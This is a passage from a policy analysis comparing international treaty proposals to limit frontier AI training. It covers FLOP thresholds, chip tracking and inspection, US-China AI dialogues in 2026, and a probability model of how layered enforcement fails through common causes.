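The most detailed plan for the chips a state does declare comes from MIRI, the research institute that has criticised deterrence by sabotage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep using existing models.

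The limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that models trained at any fixed limit will improve as methods do. The limit would have prohibited two well-known models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). The draft also caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

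Under the treaty, governments would gather their AI chips into monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is too long to be useful. But they would pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold for monitored training in 18 days, so below the main limit the treaty would depend partly on people reporting what they do with their own machines.

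Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, between periodic visits. Their first task is to tell whether the chips are running finished models or training new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten list methods inspectors might use: tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, features built into the chips, and repeating a declared job to check the reported result. When these checks cannot give enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the hardware off, and inspectors then continuously verify that it stays off.

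Sampling could reduce the work of inspection. Ansari describes a scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which chips regularly record fingerprints of the model they are training, and inspectors examine the records of a sample of chips. If a state secretly used 2,900 chips at a site of 100,000 for a run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors who examined 79 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of including one of the 2,900. For a run of 10^24 FLOP on 290 chips, they would need to examine about 790 to have the same chance. Both numbers are manageable, but the method works only if the state cannot falsify the records, and chipmakers have not yet built in protection against that.

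Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if the old stock soon becomes a small share of the total. They think voluntary declarations would not be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore search together, using trade records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The draft treaty also restricts research that would make models more capable. Inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

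All this applies only to a state that stays in the treaty. A state that expelled the inspectors could use its declared chips for forbidden training, and 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the draft allows both to remain so that people can keep using current AI.

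Scher and colleagues believe that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. That is a strong claim, because a run that breaks their limit needs only 290 chips, about one in 70,000 of the world's stock, and satellites would detect almost nothing at a site that size. The plan can work only if investigators account for nearly every chip or informers report the ones they miss. It would work much better against a state that needed at least 10,000 chips to get a useful result.

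### Where other drafts draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set a limit on training. The highest limits are a thousand times the lowest.

| Proposal | Forbids training runs above | H100s for such a run in 100 days | Limit on the size of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | None given |
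| *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s |

The last two proposals are stricter than their training limits suggest, because they also cap a cluster's speed. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Under the limit in *Keep the Future Human*, it would need just over nine months. Both proposals also require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and for clusters of at least about 100 H100s in *A Narrow Path* or 1,000 in *Keep the Future Human*.

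A higher limit is easier to verify. *A Narrow Path* would forbid clusters starting at about the size that satellites can find if nobody hides them, and Aguirre's proposal would forbid them starting at a size that would be difficult to hide. But both would let companies train much more capable models, under licence, than the MIRI draft would. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, a limit at 10^27 would not protect anyone, even if inspectors could verify it. Protection would then depend on the licensing thresholds at 10^25, which are as hard to check at a hidden site as the threshold in *Toward a Global Regime*.

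The other four documents concentrate on verification and set no limit. One is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), in which Mauricio Baker, who had earlier compared AI with nuclear arms control, worked with several colleagues on a scheme of six layers. By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, it covers all three jobs:

- At declared sites it uses inspectors, cameras, inspections at short notice, security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, cryptographic proofs of what a site trained, and repeats of declared jobs.
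- For new chips it uses production tracking, a register of locations, and reports of how owners use their computing power.
- To find hidden chips it uses satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals, whistleblowers and human sources.

Baker and colleagues' scheme is mainly a way of observing what a state does, whereas the MIRI draft also constrains the hardware, with remote off-switches and limits on chips' speed or connections. Governments would probably find it easier to accept an inspection body that only observes, but such a body depends more on how they respond to what it finds.

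Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Two, *Toward a Global Regime* and *Keep the Future Human*, list no measure for finding hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the literature focuses on controlling declared chips and gives less attention to the other two jobs. They don't recommend moving all research effort to detection, though, because progress there may be harder.

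### Tools that are not ready

Ansari rated twenty hardware-related measures on a four-step scale: ready for use, achievable in the near term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious rating. The measures ready for use are mostly administrative, such as cloud companies' billing records, export controls, and on-site inspections. The measures he considers most important for a treaty need years of work.

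One way to detect cheating would be a chip that counts its own operations and reports the total. The H100 already has counters that track its activity, but they were designed for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor would count the operations and erase its secret keys if somebody opened the case. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip down.

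Cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show what it had trained without giving the model to a rival government. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and a verifier repeats selected stretches to check whether each leads from one snapshot to the next. Shavit suggests repeating the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because purely mathematical proofs would need too much computing at this scale. He acknowledges that researchers have not yet developed protocols that are both efficient and provably secure.

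Some chips can also run a job in a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot read, and certify afterwards which program ran there. Frontier training needs thousands of chips, but according to Ansari's sources, the H100's version of this feature did not work across several chips at once. Nvidia has suggested that its next generation would. Even if it does, the protection would have to withstand a government that physically holds the chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's study of verification, existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

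Location checks are further along. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and in practice closer, since signals move more slowly in cables. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check would help a treaty body keep its register of declared chips current, but it would not find a hidden chip that doesn't reply.

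By the estimate mentioned earlier, work on chips that count their own operations would produce a usable stock between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if it started at the end of 2026. The millions of chips already sold would not have this feature, so inspectors would still have to monitor them by other means or have them switched off.

Ansari worries that governments can require such features only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the features. His sources disagree about how far behind China is. One describes its industry as generations behind in key equipment, while another finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. If the second is right, a treaty could not rely on Western chip-makers to build verification into every chip, and China would have to build it into its own.

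A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore depend on inspectors living near data centres, cameras, and a willingness to shut a site down when in doubt. Ansari rates ordinary inspections as ready for use, but cites an assessment that the most demanding kind, with surprise visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Governments may also object, because inspectors who can see enough to verify a training run can probably see commercial and military secrets, and a chip that a foreign body can disable would give that body power over a country's economy.

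### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Any of these plans would need the United States and China to agree to inspections. The two countries do talk about AI, but about much easier subjects. In September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, they held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). The two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year.

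Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the talks later that month. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the talks concern a ban on superintelligence. China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the exchanges but regarded the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

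Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two governments aimed to run the incident channel and share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of the technology. The Russian state outlet Sputnik covered the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News reported that the governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round.

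These announced topics include neither verification nor any limit on training. An incident channel depends on the country that had the accident to report it, but it could still be useful for a later treaty. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and reach full inspections in stages. Regular accident reports would also give each side some experience of whether the other tells the truth.

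Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The promise would also be very hard to check, because an inspector could count every chip in a command centre and still not know whether an officer had made the decision or only approved a machine's choice.

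Both governments also have reasons to keep the talks narrow. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for human control of AI, but his meeting with Trump came three days after the Commerce Department issued its new limits on remote access to chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If China opened its data centres to American inspectors, it would show the country that restricts its chip supply where its chips are.

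## Combining the enforcement points, and how they can fail together

Governments can use the other enforcement points while Washington and Beijing are still talking. Most detailed plans for slowing frontier AI combine several of them, in the hope that one control will stop what another misses. Combining them works only if the controls reach the same actor and do not all fail for the same reason.

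### Five plans and whom they reach

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with three parts. New chips would have built-in limits, such as a cap on the operations they can perform or a lock that stops them when a licence runs out. A register would track each chip from factory to user, and cloud companies would check their customers. Governments would control exports and could cap the number of chips made. The locks and customer checks mainly constrain firms and groups, while the export controls constrain states that cannot make their own chips. Chips sold before the plan began would have no locks, and the plan includes no method for finding those that a state had hidden.

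*A Narrow Path* relies more on permission. Its first author had earlier proposed a simpler treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), with a ban on AI systems trained above an agreed amount of compute and negotiations on an agency to enforce it. The later plan adds licences for developers and large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten also list approval before large training runs, customer checks, off-switches, a chip register, and searches using satellites, aircraft and power records. They list no export controls or limits on renting chips to outsiders, so a country that refused to sign could presumably keep buying or renting chips.

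The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the widest coverage. It proposes that each government find and register the chips in its own country, using methods suited to the target. Undercover police could pose as chip sellers to catch private buyers, and governments could pay owners to hand chips in. Software updates that report a chip's location would help against individuals and small groups, but probably not against a state, which could defeat them.

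The draft is weakest against its two founders, the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that would have to agree unanimously to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would keep running its own intelligence operations, which might still expose a hidden site in the other country, but the council could not compel that country to open it.

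*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) uses access to chips as the incentive at every level. A company that refused national regulation could not amass advanced chips. The rules might at first require advance notice of large training runs, and later approval for each one. An International AI Agency would certify national rules, and a country without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could then form a single partnership with companies to run frontier training, which would seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase.

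Belfield assumes that frontier training will stay too expensive for all but the largest companies. He thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars. He accepts that better algorithms or training across scattered sites would weaken the case for the institutions he proposes. He gives little attention to groups that would settle for older capabilities, and an import ban would have less effect on a state that makes its own chips.

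Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a looser combination in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, but he did not call for a halt. He wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own rules (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which he expects to be considerably harder (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls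 For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company can notice an unfamiliar training method or an unreleased model that people counting chips would miss, but they can work only where the company and its government let them in. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would still leave them free to use those capabilities in-house.

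Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) added principles for legislation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes them as a minimum of five elements and notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption, a federal law that would override state laws. Legislation would bind companies that refuse to volunteer, but only those within the jurisdiction of the government that passed it.

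| Plan | Aimed at firms | Aimed at rogue groups | Aimed at states | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | Locks in chips, customer checks | Chip register, customer checks | Export controls, production caps, inspectors | A state with hidden chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences, approval of large runs | Customer checks, chip register | Inspectors, satellites, power records | A state that stays outside |
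| MIRI draft | National bans, monitored sites | 16-chip limit, police work | Inspectors, refusal of chips, force | The United States or China, if it vetoes an inspection; small hidden sites |
| Belfield's institutions | Regulation as a condition of buying chips | Chip register, protection of models from theft | Certification as a condition of importing chips | A state that makes its own chips; groups with older capabilities |
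| Amodei's steps | Evaluators, shared limits | Protection of models from theft | Talks, limits on chip sales to China | Most groups; any state that refuses to talk |

### How one control can strengthen another

A treaty binds states, which then make laws that bind companies. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote regulations for American companies. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to apply the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the MIRI draft, each member would likewise have to make forbidden training illegal on its territory. Companies might also accept a licence more readily if their foreign competitors needed one too.

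Licensing would give cloud companies and chip sellers the list of approved developers they now lack, and losing access to chips would harm a developer far more than most fines.

Chip tracking helps inspectors by cutting off new supplies to hidden sites. Suppose smugglers add 200,000 chips a year to a hidden stock, and inspectors find 20% of the stock each year. The stock will settle at a million chips, where inspectors find as many each year as smugglers add. If tracking stops nine-tenths of the smuggling, the stock settles at 100,000. If tracking stops all of it, a stock of 660,000, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China, shrinks to about 71,000 in ten years.

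These rates are invented, and the last chips would probably be the best hidden. Even 71,000 H100s could do 24 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at the same time. Tracking greatly reduces the inspectors' work over the years but gives little protection in the treaty's first months.

National registration would also save international inspectors some work. Scher and colleagues would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering clusters just above the 16-chip limit could take until the second year. Since a few large sites hold most of the chips, starting with the largest clusters would quickly bring most of the world's capacity under control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the delay gives owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

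Controls that support one another can also depend on one another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares hardware limits, tracking and regulation to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. If each has an independent 90% chance of working, all three work only 73% of the time (0.9^3). Backups make failure less likely, because only one of them has to work. The same paper calls its design "layered and resilient", but a control that the system cannot work without is not a backup. Customer checks are essential if the chip register relies on them for its data, but they are a backup if the register can reveal a forbidden cluster without them.

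### Countries that stay out or leave

If the United States and China signed a treaty, they would still have to persuade every other country to join. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to do so, partly because only members could own large AI clusters or make AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the treaty. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. That includes the processors in phones and laptops, so a country that stayed out might lose access to those as well as to AI chips.

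Companies in a non-member country could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use. The coalition could later end these rentals and also cut off access to finished AI models. Members could trade chips with each other fairly freely, but sales of chip-making machines would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

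Beyond trade restrictions, the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes (the theory section discussed their limits as a deterrent). A member that used force would have to publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A target country that had never signed would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues justify early strikes by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the target and its allies would surely dispute that reading.

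The forum writer eva b has proposed a separate agreement for a coalition that starts small. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and limit imports of AI services from non-members. Countries that held out would face targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and eventually full economic isolation. The import limits would hurt a holdout's own AI companies, which might then press their government to join. The pressure depends on the size of the members' markets. A few small countries could hardly isolate China, but a coalition led by the United States and China could isolate almost any other country.

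The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party either, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would be especially important because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

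A member could leave the MIRI treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines under supervision. North Korea's departure from the nuclear treaty suggests that a state leaving to break the rules would not cooperate. Scher and colleagues mention several stronger options: China and the United States could each hold an off-switch for the other's clusters, chips could need regular approval from several governments, or members could keep important hardware in third countries. Each option would weaken a departing state's control of its own chips, which would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

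### What four layers would miss

The usual case for combining controls rests on multiplication. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often any of these controls would fail against a forbidden training run. Suppose a violator has to get past four layers, each of which misses 30% of violations. If the layers fail independently, together they miss

0.3^4 = 0.0081,

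or about 0.8%.

Now suppose there is also a 25% chance that one cause, such as a government deciding to protect the violator, defeats all four layers. Let c be the chance of this common cause, m the share that each layer misses otherwise, and n the number of layers. The share M that gets through is

M = c + (1 − c) × m^n.

With c at 25%, M = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.0081, or about 26%. A fifth layer lowers M from 25.6% to 25.2%. With four layers, reducing c to 15% lowers M to 16%.

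| Number of layers | No common cause | 5% chance of a common cause | 25% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 48% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 32% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 25.2% |

Adding a layer helps more when each layer is weak. Epoch AI's median guess is that only 25% of chip smuggling shows up in reported cases. If each layer missed 75% of violations, four layers would miss 49% and a fifth would reduce that to 43%. Governments with weak controls can therefore gain from adding more, while those with good controls gain more by removing whatever could defeat them all at once.

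Four layers with a 25% chance (c) of all failing together from a common cause stop 74% of violations. That is enough to deter the theory section's firm, which complied at 57% even when it risked only a fine, but not its determined state, which needed 91%. Four layers would deter that state only if c were below about 8%, and no number of layers would be enough if c were above 9%.

The formula also assumes that every violator has to pass every layer, which is rarely true. A group that buys smuggled chips doesn't go through a cloud company's checks, and a state does not apply for a licence. In a plan with four layers, only one or two may apply to them.

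Some controls also guard different routes to the same thing. Suppose a group can try to rent chips and, if that fails, try to buy them. If each check misses 30% of attempts, the group gets chips 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 9% if it had to pass both checks, as it would if smuggled chips could be run only at a site that also checked its tenants. An arrest after the first attempt would also help by preventing the group from trying the other route.

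### What can defeat every layer at once

Nobody knows the right value for c. Of the seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the treaty, one got a bomb, or 14%. That share includes every way the controls could fail. But seven cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and some secret programmes may have escaped notice.

When enforcement points fail together against a determined state, the common cause is usually the state's power over its own territory, courts and cloud companies, and eventually over its chip supply. The US government could also cause many of them to fail at once, because it backs most of the controls now in force and can reverse them.

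| Enforcement point | How a determined state can defeat it | How a reversal in Washington can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer licensing | It exempts its own project or orders a firm to run it secretly | It repeals reporting duties, as in January 2025 |
| Cloud checks | It takes over its cloud companies | It drops customer checks or limits on remote access |
| Supply controls | It buys through front companies, then makes its own chips | It permits sales it used to refuse, as with the H200 |
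| Verified treaty | It hides sites, expels inspectors or leaves | It leaves, as it left the Iranian nuclear agreement |

A state can also protect a firm or a group, and a violator that can move can choose a country that will protect it. A 25% chance of protection makes sense for an actor that has to stay where it is and depend on the local government. For a mobile group, the chance is closer to 100% if even one suitable host exists and the group can reach it. Other governments then have to rely on keeping chips out of that country or pressuring its leaders.

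In the United States, a single policy change has already removed several controls at once. Revoking the executive order of October 2023 removed both developer reporting and the planned cloud checks, and most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also combined several controls, later lapsed in a similar way.

Dividing the layers between governments would reduce this danger. Suppose two governments run two of the four layers each, and each government has an independent 25% chance of abandoning its share. Each pair then misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3^2, or 32%. A violator gets past both pairs about 10% of the time, compared with 26% when one government runs all four layers. The EU's powers over developers already provide some of this protection against a change in US policy. But the two governments are not fully independent, because the United States can threaten tariffs if the EU acts against American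 companies.

The layers also share a technical weakness, since nearly all of them count chips or FLOP. A new method that needs far fewer chips may get past the licensing threshold, the cloud company's warning, the export limit and the satellite search. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, which by one estimate cut the computing needed for a given performance about 7-fold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. They would restrict research partly for this reason. Amodei's evaluators could also help, since they might notice a new method before anyone outside the company.

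A less obvious problem is that export officials, investigators and treaty inspectors would all start from the sales records of a few chip companies. If those records placed chips at a site that no longer had them, as Nvidia's may have done in the Megaspeed case, several layers of enforcement would have the same error. Inspectors would have to count the chips on site to find it, because the paperwork of every layer could agree.

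### The value of partial coverage

Supporters of partial controls say they gain time and make violations more expensive. Amodei believes one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels would be valuable if companies used them to improve safety, according to The Indian Express. The calculation supports this view more than the 26% figure suggests. With no controls, every violation succeeds. Even with a 25% chance of a common cause of failure, one layer reduces the share of violations that succeed to 48%, and a second reduces it to 32%. Those two layers achieve about nine-tenths of the reduction possible with any number of layers. The calculation also leaves out the value of delay, although a control that held a project up for a year might be worth having even if the project eventually succeeded.

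Partial controls would gain an uncertain amount of time. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. They disagree with Amodei about how much time is enough. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough, and that the world should be ready for a pause of decades. Someone who expects two years to be enough can reasonably accept controls that Scher and colleagues would consider a failure.

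Other critics say that partial controls handicap only those who comply. This is true of controls that a violator can ignore. In the formula, a voluntary pledge has an m of 100% for a company that never signed it, so adding it to two working layers leaves the miss rate at 9%. The pledge still handicaps the companies that did sign. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole frontier. thezvi also criticises Anthropic for continuing to race to superintelligence while trying to set a good example, because the race itself draws others in.

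The criticism is weaker for controls that also hold back outsiders. Suppose the companies that pause have ten times the computing power of those that do not. If outsiders' training runs grow 5-fold a year, as frontier runs have done, and better methods make each unit of computing 3 times as useful every year, the outsiders catch up in about 10 months. If chip controls limit the growth in their computing to 2-fold a year, they need about 15 months. That adds only five months, which is useful if the companies that paused have a plan for them. With no progress in methods, the same controls would mean outsiders needed 40 months instead of 17, so restrictions on research would make chip controls more valuable.

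Amodei would combine slower progress at home with chip restrictions on China, which fits this reasoning. But the restrictions may make his third step harder, because China would be negotiating limits on AI with a country that was trying to keep it behind, and might suspect that the limits had the same purpose. Scher and colleagues would instead let all members buy AI chips for supervised use, so a state that joined would gain access rather than lose it.

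A third group believes that only an agreement between the leading states would be enough. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that humanity can survive superintelligence only if governments restrict its development globally, and that rules on releasing models would not be enough. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by ControlAI's founder, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If he is right and governments come to believe it, the state in the theory section would have little to gain from cheating, and a much weaker treaty could deter it.

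The calculation partly supports this third view. An agreement between the United States and China could lower c more than any extra layer, because those two governments have the most power to protect a large project or cut off its chips. If it reduced c from 25% to 5%, four layers would miss 5.8% of violations. But an agreement with a single layer of inspection would miss 34%, more than four layers would miss without an agreement. Neither partial controls at a c of 25% nor an agreement without such controls can deter the determined state.

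An agreement would also add a common cause of failure, because either of two member governments could end it. If they ran separate controls instead, both would have to fail before a violator got through. If each government had an independent 10% chance of leaving the agreement within a decade, the chance of at least one leaving would be 19% (1 − 0.9^2). The off-switches and foreign storage that Scher and colleagues mention are meant for this case, because they would still work after a member had left.

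Scher and colleagues see partial controls as steps toward their treaty. They recommend that governments start now to track chips, keep the chip supply in a small group of countries, and set up hotlines between the United States and China. Joint declarations and early notice of large training runs would follow, and then binding limits. Amadori objects to plans that stop at the early steps. Whether the early steps lead to the later ones depends partly on which controls governments choose. A chip register that both countries can inspect helps prepare for a treaty, but an export ban aimed at one of them may give that country a reason to build its own chip industry, which would let it do without a treaty.
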